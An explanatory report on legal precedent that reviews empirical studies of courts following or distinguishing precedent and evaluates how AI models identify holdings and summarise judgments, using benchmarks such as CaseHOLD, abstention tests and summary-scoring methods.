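| 1962 | 13 | 6 | 68% | 25 | 24 | 51% |
| 1982 | 14 | 23 | 38% | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| 2002 | 16 | 110 | 13% | 23 | 65 | 26% |
| 2012 | 10 | 157 | 6% | 7 | 85 | 8% |

Up to 1972, judges resisted about half of the precedents they treated as possibly controlling, but by 2012 they resisted fewer than one in ten. The decline remained after Devins and Klein controlled for the age of the precedent, the type of case, the judges' workload, and whether presidents of different parties had appointed the two sets of judges.

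District judges resisted their appeals court 8 times in the 1932 sample and 10 times in the 2012 sample. The percentage of cases in which they resisted seems to have fallen because they cited and followed far more appeals court decisions. Devins and Klein think computer searches are one reason for the increase, because a lawyer can now find a sentence that fits an argument without reading the rest of the opinion. Another is that young law clerks write more of the opinions, and clerks may be reluctant to challenge a higher court. If so, some of the deference comes from how opinions are drafted, and judges may feel no more bound than their predecessors did.

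Karl Llewellyn listed sixty-four ways a court could use a precedent, including following, expanding, redirecting and avoiding it. His account of judges choosing between strict and loose readings fits the district courts of 1932 much better than those of 2012. Lower courts that resisted a precedent could help change the law. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer could not restrict where or to whom others resold its goods once it had parted with them. Over the next decade lower courts distinguished that ruling 35 times and followed it 23 times. The Court overruled it in 1977 and mentioned the lower courts' efforts to limit its reach.

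Across all nine years, 277 of the 317 instances of resistance were cases of distinguishing. This fits Lamond's account, in which distinguishing leaves the earlier decision intact. But district judges cannot overrule a higher court, so distinguishing is the obvious choice whatever theory they hold. The figures do suggest that, in practice, the limits of a precedent are more likely to be found in how judges distinguish it than in what they reject as dictum. The 200 opinions from 2012 contain 17 instances of resistance, whereas Klein and Devins found that district courts refused to follow a statement because it was dictum in only about one of every 2,300 cases.

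### Who controls the holding and who controls the dicta

Judges may care about the distinction between holding and dicta when they write opinions, even if they seldom act on it when they read them. In *Holding versus Dicta*, Hall, Macher and Khun (2017) studied the US Supreme Court, where justices bargain over the wording of the majority opinion. They argued that the median justice of the majority controls the holding, while the opinion's author controls the dicta. Earlier researchers had all assumed that one justice controls the entire text, and disagreed over whether the author, the median justice of the whole court or the median justice of the majority has the most influence.

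Hall and colleagues tested this using concurring opinions, without labelling any sentence as holding or dictum. A justice who writes a special concurrence votes for the result but does not accept the majority's reasoning, which they took as a sign of disagreement with the holding. A justice who writes a general concurrence joins the majority opinion and adds something, which they took as often a sign of disagreement with the dicta. If the theory is right, justices far from the majority's median should tend to write special concurrences, and justices far from the author should tend to write general ones. The concurrences supported the theory.

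The method avoids the dispute over how to label an opinion, but its signals are rough. A justice who dislikes an opinion's rule may still join it to preserve a majority, and a justice may write a general concurrence to explain the holding rather than to object to an aside. The method also relies on the necessity definition, since Hall and colleagues describe a holding as a rule needed to resolve the case.

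Even so, the result fits Judge Leval's experience that colleagues check each other's dicta less carefully than the reasoning behind the outcome. It also gives more reason to worry if lower courts follow dicta as readily as holdings, because words that one justice largely controlled can then have the same effect as a rule that the majority bargained over.

### Arguments against facts at the European Court of Human Rights

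Evidence about precedent can come from whether courts follow a higher court's words, and also from whether the contents of old cases help to predict new ones. In *What About the Precedent*, Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) statistically tested Halsbury's view of the binding part of a case against Goodhart's. They used a precedent's arguments to represent Halsbury's view and its facts to represent Goodhart's.

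They used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments put the facts and the legal reasoning under separate headings, so a program can split them. The researchers kept 9,585 cases that cited at least one other case in their collection. They trained a model to predict, for each case, which Articles of the Convention the court found the state had violated.

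Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the outcome remains once someone knows something else. If *O* is the outcome and *F* the facts of the new case, then

H(*O* | *F*) = −Σ *p*(*o*, *f*) ln *p*(*o* | *f*)

where the sum runs over all combinations of outcomes and facts. The entropy is zero if the facts settle the outcome completely. Natural logarithms give the answer in units called nats, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of about 0.69 nats.

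Mutual information measures how much the uncertainty falls when the person learns something more. If *A* stands for the arguments and outcomes of the cited precedents, the information they add is

MI(*O*; *A* | *F*) = H(*O* | *F*) − H(*O* | *A*, *F*)

Replacing *A* with *G*, the facts and outcomes of the same precedents, gives the figure for Goodhart. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Valvoda and colleagues used their model's estimates. They averaged the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each case's actual outcome. This average, called cross-entropy, is lower when the model predicts better. The last column of the table shows it converted back into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct set of Articles.

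| What the model read | Cross-entropy | Information added | Share of 2.99 | Typical probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the new case | 2.99 | – | – | 5.0% |
| Those facts, plus the precedents' facts | 2.81 | 2.99 − 2.81 = 0.18 | 6% | 6.0% |
| Those facts, plus the precedents' arguments | 2.68 | 2.99 − 2.68 = 0.31 | 10% | 6.9% |

The arguments helped the model more than the facts did, and the difference was statistically significant. Neither helped much, since about 90% of the uncertainty remained after the model had read the arguments.

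Valvoda and colleagues' abstract gives 0.38 nats for the arguments, but their results give 0.31. They also write that the facts share "58% less" information, and later that the arguments give nearly 58% more. Neither percentage matches the results, in which the arguments provide 0.31 nats and the facts 0.18. By those figures, the facts provide 42% less than the arguments, and the arguments provide 72% more than the facts. The 58% is probably the ratio 0.18 / 0.31, which means the facts provide 58% as much as the arguments. For the arguments, 0.31 is the safer figure because it follows from the cross-entropies.

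### Facts did better for some rights

The result varied by Article. The precedents' facts helped more than their arguments for Article 2 (the right to life), Article 4 (slavery and forced labour), Article 9 (thought, conscience and religion) and Article 11 (assembly and association). The arguments helped more for Article 3 (torture), Article 6 (fair trial), Article 8 (private and family life) and Article 10 (expression). These last four Articles account for a gap of about 0.12 nats in favour of the arguments, nearly as much as the overall difference of 0.13.

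Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges rely on comparing facts when a legal concept is hard to define. The right to life raises questions about abortion and euthanasia, for example, while the ban on torture has no exceptions. This is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the results. Article 3 also forbids "degrading treatment", which is hardly precise. The numbers for the rarer Articles are also very small. For several Articles the estimated information is negative, by as much as 0.007 nats, which must be estimation error because the true quantity cannot be negative. The gap in favour of facts is 0.004 nats for Article 2 and 0.009 for Article 4, so these could easily be noise. The researchers note that they had too few cases per Article for conclusive tests.

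### What the comparison can show

The European Court of Human Rights has no formal doctrine of binding precedent. Valvoda and colleagues argue that it behaves as if it had one, citing the court's guidance for lawyers, a former judge and other scholars. That may be enough for studying how a court stays consistent with itself, but it is not much help in studying a trial judge who must follow a superior court's holding and may ignore its dicta.

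The model also received little text. Valvoda and colleagues cut the facts of the new case to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and allowed another 512 for the precedents. Each case cited about ten precedents in the collection on average, so the model received little more than the opening of the first one or two. In this court's judgments, the legal section usually opens by naming the Article that the applicant relies on, whereas the factual section does not mention the Convention's Articles. A model given the start of the arguments could therefore predict better by learning which right was in dispute, without learning anything from the reasoning. Both versions of the model did receive the precedents' outcomes, which list the Articles violated, but if the court found no violation, the outcome would not show which Article was in dispute.

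A more basic problem is that the two halves of a judgment are poor stand-ins for the two theories. Goodhart wanted only the material facts, but the factual section of a human rights judgment contains everything that happened to the applicant, including earlier proceedings in domestic courts. The legal section contains dicta, summaries of older cases and discussion of the important facts, along with any rule the court lays down. A better result for the legal section is therefore compatible with Goodhart's theory and several others.

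Predicting an outcome is also different from explaining what binds. If a court has condemned the conditions in one prison fifty times, the prison's name is an excellent predictor of the outcome of the fifty-first case, but no theory of precedent makes the name part of the holding. A rule can also bind without helping much to predict outcomes, because few disputes about it reach the court if states obey it.

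### A search test with a similar result

Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024), in *ECtHR-PCR*, avoided two of these problems. They collected 15,729 judgments of the same court and built a search task in which a program, given only the facts of a new case, had to rank all the earlier cases so that those the judges went on to cite came near the top. For the most recent cases, from 2018 to 2022, the program had to find about 12 cited cases among some 14,000. The programs could read long documents, so the researchers did not have to cut each judgment to its opening. The query also left out the legal reasoning, so it contained no hints from the judge's own discussion of the precedents.

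Santosh and colleagues ran the search on the earlier cases' facts alone, then on their legal sections alone. The table shows the share of cited cases that each program placed in its top 50 and top 1,000.

| Program | Facts: top 50 | Law: top 50 | Facts: top 1,000 | Law: top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 19.5% | 22.7% | 52.6% | 62.5% |
| Neural model, one encoder for queries and cases | 18.9% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 62.4% |
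| Neural model, separate encoders | 17.0% | 23.7% | 60.8% | 66.9% |

The legal sections did better in every comparison, though one gap was tiny, and they usually did better than the full judgments too. Santosh and colleagues suggest that the legal section already discusses the facts that matter, so the factual section mostly adds distraction. That explanation supports the objection that "arguments" in these experiments include Goodhart's material facts.

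The researchers, like Valvoda and colleagues, read the result as further evidence for Halsbury's view. It strengthens the finding that the legal section is the more useful half of these judgments, because the method was different and much less of the text was missing. It is weaker evidence about what binds, because judges cite cases for many purposes, including background, contrast and procedure, and the search task counts all these citations as equally correct. The researchers also put each judgment's summary of domestic law into the legal section, so a program could find an earlier case partly because both cases involved the same country's criminal code.

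Both experiments used cases from a single court, which usually issues one main judgment and labels its facts. To test Goodhart's theory more directly, researchers would have to mark the facts each court treated as material and compare them with the rule it stated, instead of comparing whole sections.

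## How well AI models identify holdings, and what the tests measure

The experiments on human rights cases compared whole sections of judgments. Most tests of whether a language model can pick out a holding use much shorter texts. The best known, CaseHOLD, uses judges' parentheticals as its answers. Zheng, Guha and colleagues introduced it in *Assessing Self-Supervised Learning for Law and the CaseHOLD Dataset* (2021).

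### How CaseHOLD works

Zheng and colleagues wrote a program that searched American opinions for citations followed by a parenthetical, which often begins with the word "holding". The program replaced each parenthetical with a placeholder. The model reads the passage around the citation and picks the missing words from five candidates. The four wrong candidates are parentheticals from other citations, which the program chose for wording similar to the right answer, but not too similar. This produced more than 53,000 questions without lawyers labeling them, and 5,314 of these form the test set.

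Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, reproduces a question from a case about the Coast Guard. The court had written that officers may stop an American ship on the high seas for a safety inspection without a warrant, and may search it more intrusively if they have reasonable suspicion. For the point about intrusive searches it cited *United States v. Wright-Barker* (1986). The candidates for the missing parenthetical, in shortened form, were:

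- A law on forfeiting property is subject to the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.
- The ban applies to the states, so state courts can no longer use evidence seized in breach of it.
- Satellite-based monitoring did not breach the defendant's rights under the ban.
- A requirement of reasonable suspicion for searches on the high seas is compatible with the ban.
- Prisoners' protection from unreasonable strip searches survives an earlier decision.

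The fourth candidate is correct, and all eight models that Arvin tested chose it. Someone who had never heard of *Wright-Barker* could also have chosen it, because no other candidate mentions the sea. The test does not include the opinion in *Wright-Barker*.

Another of Arvin's examples concerns the filed rate doctrine, which holds a regulated company to the prices it has filed with its regulator. One candidate answer states when the doctrine does not apply, and another states only that "the doctrine does not apply in such circumstances". Both could be true of the cited case, but the test counts only the judge's own wording as correct. The eight models split among three answers.

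### Scores from 2021 to 2026

The best model in 2021 was a small one that Zheng and colleagues trained from scratch on 3.4 million American decisions. It scored 0.695 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five answer positions. Guessing would score about 0.2, and a law student scored 0.94 on a pilot version of the test.

By 2025 general-purpose models could match most of the specialised ones. Arvin gave eight of them the test questions with no examples and no extra training. GPT-4o did best, with a macro F1 of 0.744, and larger models scored higher within each family. The best earlier specialised model in Arvin's comparison had reached 0.770.

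All eight models gave the same answer to 2,165 questions, which is 41% of the test by the published counts, though Arvin's text says 34%. Of these shared answers, 92.1% were right, so on about 170 questions all eight models chose the same answer and it was not the one the judge had written. A lawyer would have to read those questions to learn whether the models shared a mistake or had found an answer that fits just as well.

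In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested ten newer or cheaper models in October 2026. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 88.2% of the time, and the other five models that generate text scored between 67.4% and 77.6%. The remaining four were decision models, a recent type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. One of them, Perplexity's pplx-decider, scored 88.1% at about 1/55 of Gemini's cost. Demir found that macro F1 and accuracy differ by no more than 0.002 on this test, so these figures are comparable with the earlier ones.

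Different prompts can account for differences of a few points between studies. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.4% in Demir's test but 62.2% in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), which averaged results over five prompting strategies.

Demir chose inexpensive models and ran the text-generating ones at or near their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest current models would probably score above 88%. There is little direct evidence of how those models score. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on Thomson Reuters's own model, includes CaseHOLD in a large set of legal tests, but its main comparison with models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 gives scores only for broad categories of task.

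Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, turned CaseHOLD into a proofreading task for stronger models. They put a parenthetical back into each of 50,579 passages, using a wrong one in 2,102 of them, and had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol find the wrong ones. This was one of ten tasks in law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. On samples of 100 documents, half of which the models were supposed to find, the three models averaged F1 scores of 92.9% to 94.0% across the ten tasks. When they had to search half of each full collection, Opus 5.5 had the best average, 64.4%.

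The averages suggest that the models could judge a single document much better than they could search thousands, though they do not show how well the models did on CaseHOLD alone. The two OpenAI models mostly wrote search rules instead of reading everything. In runs that did this on CaseHOLD and two other tasks, 84% to 98% of the missed targets were in documents whose text the model had never seen. A model that judges individual citations well could therefore do poorly when a law firm gives it a large archive to check.

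### Whether the models remember the cases

CaseHOLD's questions come from public opinions, which developers have probably included in their training data. A model might therefore recognise a passage or case name and recall the answer. Arvin tested for this by having GPT-4o-mini replace every case name and citation with a fictitious one while keeping the legal discussion. GPT-4o's macro F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

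Demir repeated the check on 406 questions and added two more versions. In one, the model read the passage without the citation to the case it had to describe, and in the other, it saw only that citation and the five candidates. The table gives accuracy for four of the ten models.

| Model | Original passage | Fictitious names and citations | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
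| pplx-decider | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 34.7% |

The better models can often match a bare citation to its parenthetical, so they know a good deal of case law. They don't seem to depend on that knowledge, because their scores barely fall when they can't use it. These checks cannot rule out that a model saw the passages in training. Arvin's rewriting typically changed about a tenth of the text, which may leave enough for a model to recognise.

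When the citation was removed, so that Gemini wasn't told which case was being described, it chose the right "holding" 83.5% of the time. It must have worked mainly from the citing judge's argument, choosing the candidate that would best support the sentence before it. This suggests that the test partly measures a skill other than reading an opinion to find its holding, though it is a useful one that lawyers also have.

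### When the right answer is missing

In ordinary research, the case a lawyer needs may not be among the search results. Demir tested how models handle this by adding a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is the one the case is cited for. Demir replaced the right answer in a random 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a similarly worded parenthetical from another question, making the sixth option correct. The other 3,644 questions still included the right answer.

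Generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions where none of the choices was right. In one of these questions, the passage explained that a court should not introduce a remedy because it looks better in hindsight. All six generative models chose the substitute holding, which was about late claims and late requests for a remedy, while three of the four decision models answered "none". The table shows seven of the ten models.

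| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy with answers missing | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 78.4% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 62.1% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 56.5% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 50.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
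| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.9% | 73.6% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| Jev (decision model) | 78.3% | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

A model's accuracy on the original test doesn't reliably show how cautious it is. Gemini and pplx-decider scored about the same on that test, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding far more often when the right one was missing. Jev was the most cautious model, though it scored about ten points lower than both on the original test. Its caution also led it to reject about a quarter of the right answers, while every generative model rejected fewer than 8%.

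GPT-6 Luna was also confident in some of its wrong answers. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had it give its confidence with each answer. When none of the holdings offered was right but it picked one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%.

Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one, and sent the rest to a person. On the 3,720 questions that Demir had set aside for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, where the right holding was there but a person had to check, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation costs *k* times as much as an unnecessary review, the combination is the cheaper choice when

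9.4*k* + 12.7 < 18.4*k* + 3.0

which means *k* > 9.7 / 9.0, or about 1.08. A wrong citation can lead to a fine or a lost argument, and an unnecessary review costs a lawyer some minutes, so *k* is probably well above that. Demir knows of no measured value for it.

Models can learn when to abstain. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a firm's own computer, on 10,000 questions of this kind. Before training, it answered "none" to most questions, whether or not the right holding was there. After training, it rejected only 7.2% of the right holdings, but it still picked a holding in 38.1% of the questions where none was right, about the same rate as Gemini.

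The low reasoning settings may have affected the rates by making the generative models more careless than they would be in normal use, although Demir cites research in which extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Some of the substitutes might also be fair descriptions of the cited case, since the answer key records only what one judge wrote. That probably explains few of the errors, because the substitutes were no closer in wording to the right answer than CaseHOLD's ordinary wrong answers.

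### Sentences labelled as rule, law or holding

In CaseHOLD, the model reads a passage from a later court's opinion. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) had models sort each sentence of the opinion itself into one of six classes: fact, issue, rule/law/holding, analysis, conclusion or other. They started with Texas criminal appeals that trained students had labelled by hand, then used a language model to label 2.9 million sentences from US Supreme Court opinions.

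The hand labels needed a lot of correction. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 check 4,042 of them, and it flagged 1,058 as doubtful. People reread those sentences in context and found that 273 were wrong. After also checking sentences that GPT-4 had not flagged, the researchers estimated that about 785 labels, or 19.4%, had been wrong, which would mean GPT-4 missed more errors than it found.

The machine labels for the Supreme Court did better. Two experts independently labelled 600 of the sentences, 100 from each class, and agreed with each other on 87.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. On average, they agreed with the machine labels 89.2% of the time.

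The best model on the Texas sentences was a version of LLaMA-3-8B trained for the task. Its accuracy was 85.3%, while always answering "fact" would have scored about 62%. Wang and colleagues reported results by class for another trained model, LegalBERT, whose overall accuracy was 81.3%. Its F1 was 0.92 for facts but only 0.46 for rule/law/holding. It found about 11 of the 34 test sentences in that class, and 34 sentences are too few to measure its ability precisely.

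The class itself is a bigger problem for anyone looking for holdings, because it covers any text that states or refers to a rule, a law or a holding. It includes quotations from statutes and remarks about old cases that the court goes on to reject. The researchers give the example of a sentence reporting that somebody relied on an earlier case as authority for overturning convictions based on a single witness. Their Supreme Court texts also include dissents, so a rule that only the dissenting justices accepted can get the same label as the majority's.

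The scheme labels the court's own answer to the question before it as a conclusion. The researchers' example is a ruling that the trial judge was wrong to let the jury consider rape by threats, although many lawyers would look for the holding in a sentence like that. One of the prompts defines a conclusion as "the final decision or holding by the court", while the rule class covers holdings from precedent. A model that follows the scheme perfectly will therefore put earlier cases' holdings in one class and the present case's holding in another, along with much that does not bind.

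### Questions from court databases

Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) avoided the word "holding" in *LAWMA*. Their test, CaselawQA, has 260 tasks drawn from two databases that political scientists and legal scholars use to study American courts. The model reads a majority opinion and answers a multiple-choice question, such as which side won, what area of law the case concerned, or whether the Court overruled one of its own precedents.

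Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the general-purpose models, with 78%. Lawma 8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the databases, scored 87%. A few hundred training examples were usually enough for a small model to beat the commercial ones on a task. These are early 2025 models, and current ones would probably score higher. The small model's advantage fits what Thalken and colleagues found with styles of judicial reasoning, and may likewise come partly from learning the labellers' habits.

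Most CaselawQA tasks have the advantage that their labels do not depend on a theory of precedent, so a rule theorist and a realist can agree about who won an appeal and what it was about. The task closest to this report's subject is on overruling, and its instructions exclude cases that the Court merely distinguished. A model could answer every question correctly without being able to identify the rule that a case laid down.

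### Holding and dictum in the tests

None of these tests separates holding from dictum. Valvoda and Ray came closest when they labeled one English case, *Stack v Dowden*, by hand, using Wambaugh's test.

A high score on CaseHOLD shows that a model can tell which description of a case a judge was using to support a point. Zheng and colleagues write that a holding statement gives "the conclusion of the cited case as relevant to the citing case". They also describe holdings as precedents that litigants can rely on, but nobody checked whether the statements in the dataset met that description. Judges use "holding" loosely, as Judge Leval complained, so some of the answers marked correct must be dicta. That problem matters less to someone who thinks later courts decide what a case stands for, though even then a single judge's parenthetical is only one piece of evidence.

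The test is limited mainly by its wrong answers. Suppose an opinion cited *Donoghue* as "holding that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours". The wrong answers would be parentheticals from other citations, perhaps about doctors or landlords, and a model could rule them out without identifying what *Donoghue* decided. Another opinion might cite *Donoghue* as "holding that a manufacturer owes a duty to the consumer", and the model could get that question right as well. The program that built the questions was not designed to offer both statements as answers to the same question, so a model could score 100% without ever having to choose between a broad and a narrow reading of one case.

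The missing-answer version does not change this, because a model can answer "none" by detecting that the statements offered do not fit the passage, and a statement that does fit may still be a dictum.

### Wrong citations in court

Courts deal with many filings that misuse authorities. Demir reports that on 19 October 2026 a public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, about 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The database also includes orders written by judges. Earlier that month, a federal court in New York examined filings by someone who admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for legal propositions without checking them.

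These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many accurate filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. They also include only the errors that somebody noticed. An opponent can discover that a case is invented by searching for it, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the point. The database therefore probably misses a larger share of misrepresented cases than of invented ones.

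A dictum presented as a holding is even harder to catch, because the words are in the opinion. If a lawyer wrote that *Donoghue* "held" the neighbour principle, the other side would have to notice that only one judge had stated it and then persuade the court that this mattered.

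## How to train and score AI summaries when the holding is disputed

An AI summary can also present a dictum as a holding, and whether training discourages this depends on how developers score summaries. Most developers count the words a summary shares with a human-written one, check each sentence against the opinion, or have another model work through a checklist. These methods catch many errors, but none was designed to test whether a statement binds future cases.

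### Counting shared words

ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004, compares a model's summary with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order. Precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the model's summary.

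Suppose the reference is "a landlord must clear ice within 24 hours of notice", and a model writes "a landlord need not clear ice within 24 hours of notice". The sentences share nine words, so precision is 9/11, recall is 9/10 and F1 is 0.86, although they contradict each other. Another model writes "once tenants report frozen steps, owners get one day to make them safe". This summary means nearly the same as the reference but scores zero because the two share no words.

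BERTScore, from 2019, reduces the problem by comparing numerical representations of words, so that "ice" and "frozen" partly match. It still rewards a summary for resembling the reference. If the person who wrote the reference read the case narrowly, a summary based on a broad reading will usually score lower.

### What the reference summaries contain

Researchers mostly use summaries that courts and publishers already produce. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (Akter, Çano and colleagues, 2025) lists datasets built from Indian headnotes, press summaries from the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, Canadian case briefs and Australian catchphrases. These summaries differ in what they record about the holding.

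A modern US Supreme Court syllabus describes the facts and then, after the word "Held", lists the points the Court decided, with its reasons. This format is close to the view that the stated rule binds, because the syllabus follows the opinion's statements whether or not the result required them. In *Noel Canning*, for instance, the syllabus puts the ruling on breaks within a Senate session under "Held", although that ruling favoured the side that lost.

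A press summary explains to the public who won and why. A model trained on the UK Supreme Court's press summaries learns to explain a decision, which is useful, but those summaries were not written to separate the ratio from the rest of the judgment. *CJEUSumm* (Rataj, Steffes and colleagues) has the same limitation. It contains 26,218 pairs of EU Court of Justice decisions and official press releases, in up to 23 languages.

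Headnotes list the points of law that an editor chose, so they too are closest to the view that the stated rule binds. Bhattacharya, Poddar and colleagues trained models on about 7,100 Indian Supreme Court headnotes because they had no other large source of training data (*Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Extractive Summarization of Legal Case Documents*, 2021). They accepted that the headnotes might be of poorer quality than the summaries they wanted.

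Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Legal Case Document Summarization*, had law graduates label 9,380 sentences from 50 Indian judgments. They used separate labels for the ratio and the court's ruling, so the ratio counts as part of the reasoning, not the outcome. They also noted that lawyers may want different things in a summary.

Catchphrases are index terms and do not state the holding. None of these references shows how later courts read a case, so a reference summary of an overruled decision still counts as the "correct" answer unless somebody removes it.

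### Where word counts and law students disagreed

In *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) paired 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions, dating back to 1815, with their syllabuses. They call the syllabus the gold standard for summarising majority opinions, because a lawyer employed by the Court writes it and the justices approve it. For their experiments they kept the 6,683 cases whose syllabus has a "Held" section, and trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 5,455 of them.

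They then compared its summaries with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which received no such training, and with human-written summaries from Westlaw and from Oyez, a public website about the Court. The table gives F1 scores on 622 test cases, only 156 of which had a Westlaw summary.

| Summary | Average words | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trained on syllabuses | 447 | 48.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 45.1 | 64.6 |
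| Oyez | 332 | 41.6 | 62.9 |
| Westlaw | 142 | 29.4 | 59.9 |
| Mistral, untrained | 126 | 20.0 | 54.0 |

The researchers also tried summaries from Justia, a legal website, but dropped them because they copied heavily from the syllabuses. The Justia summaries had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.97 out of 1.

Second- and third-year law students then read 33 of the opinions and ranked five summaries of each, including the official syllabus, without knowing who or what had written them. The students most often preferred GPT-4's summaries, especially for clarity. They ranked the syllabuses level with or below the models' summaries on everything except factual accuracy. They found at least one factual error in about a fifth of the trained Mistral's summaries. One described a law school applicant as Black, although the opinion strongly implied that he was white.

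Heddaya and colleagues measured how closely each automatic score matched the students' rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. ROUGE-2's match was 0.55 for including the relevant information, 0.02 for clarity and −0.32 for leaving out irrelevant information. It therefore tended to give higher scores to complete summaries, but also to padded ones. A grader based on a GPT-4 model matched the students better on clarity, though only at about 0.2 to 0.3, and no better overall.

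The study shows that readers don't necessarily prefer the summaries that most resemble a syllabus. It does not show which summaries stated the holding best, because the students ranked them on completeness, relevance, clarity and style. The sample was also small, and the students were not yet lawyers.

In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that a state had a valid interest in preserving the flag as an unalloyed symbol of the nation, but still ruled against the state. GPT-4's summary wrongly described the Court as rejecting that interest. A lawyer relying on the summary would think the Court had settled a question it had left open. Replacing "assumed" with "rejected" would hardly affect a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

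### Checking each sentence against the opinion

A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. Entailment-based scores assess textual faithfulness automatically, using a trained model to estimate how well the opinion supports the summary. AlignScore, for example, compares each sentence of the summary with the passage that supports it best, then averages the results.

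*RELexED* (Santosh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model writes better summaries when it also sees summaries of related cases, using ROUGE, BERTScore and AlignScore. On US Supreme Court opinions, adding the related summaries raised ROUGE-1 from 51.2 to 54.0 and AlignScore from 56.1 to 61.2. No lawyer checked the results because the researchers had no access to any, and they acknowledged that their measures might miss legal content that matters to professionals.

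An entailment check should catch invented facts, such as a trial in *Donoghue*. It can miss a dictum presented as a holding, as in this invented opinion:

*Ms Hale slipped on ice on the steps outside her flat. She had not told her landlord about the ice, and he had no other way of knowing. A landlord is not liable for a hazard he could not have known about, so we dismiss her claim. Had she told him, he would have had 24 hours to clear the steps.*

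A model summarises it as follows:

*Ms Hale slipped on icy steps outside her flat. The court dismissed her claim against her landlord. It held that a landlord has 24 hours to clear ice once a tenant reports it.*

The opinion's first, third, and last sentences support the summary's first, second, and third, so the summary can get full marks. But the landlord would have won whether the time limit was 24 hours or a week, so the limit is dictum if only what the result required is binding. Someone who thinks the stated rule binds would probably also call the limit dictum, because the rule the court announced was about hazards a landlord could not have known about. The summary leaves that rule out.

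The opinion never uses the word "held", even for the rule about unknown hazards, so a checker that required the word would reject a correct summary. If the model had written "added" instead of "held", it would have been right, but its score would have been about the same. Training on that score therefore does little to teach a model to choose the right verb.

If asked, a strong current model that had read the whole opinion would probably see that the ruling did not depend on the time limit. Developers could add a question to the check about whether the ruling depended on a given point. The answer is easy for *Ms Hale's* case, but for *Donoghue* they would first have to choose one of the rival tests for what a result required.

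### Checklists and GAVEL

A developer can list the information a good summary should contain and have a model check for each item, instead of comparing words. For *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with legal experts to write a 26-item checklist for summaries of lawsuits. Writing the checklist took more than ten hours. The items include the filing date, the parties, the remedy sought and the court's rulings.

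In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) extended this method and used it to score 12 models on 100 American lawsuits, 83 of them filed in 2025. The models summarised all the documents in each lawsuit, which totalled about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The reference summaries came from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, where legal experts spend one to four hours on each.

A grading model first extracts the information for each checklist item from both summaries, along with the supporting text. If an item has a single value, such as a date, it scores 1 if the grader judges the two values equal, 0.5 if one contains the other, and 0 if they differ. For items with several values, the grader matches the lists and gives credit for partial overlap. Dou and colleagues then pool the values from all the items into one F1 score.

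They found that 78% of the expert summaries also contained facts outside the checklist, so they score those separately. A third score measures how closely the writing style resembles the expert's. The overall score is

*S* = α[(1 − *r*)*C* + *rF*] + (1 − α)*W*

where *C* is the checklist score, *F* the score for other facts, *W* the style score, and *r* the share of the expert summary that lies outside the checklist. Dou and colleagues set α at 0.9, and *r* averages about 0.11. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 59.1 on the checklist, 7.3 on other facts and 71.0 on style:

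0.9 × (0.89 × 59.1 + 0.11 × 7.3) + 0.1 × 71.0 ≈ 55.2

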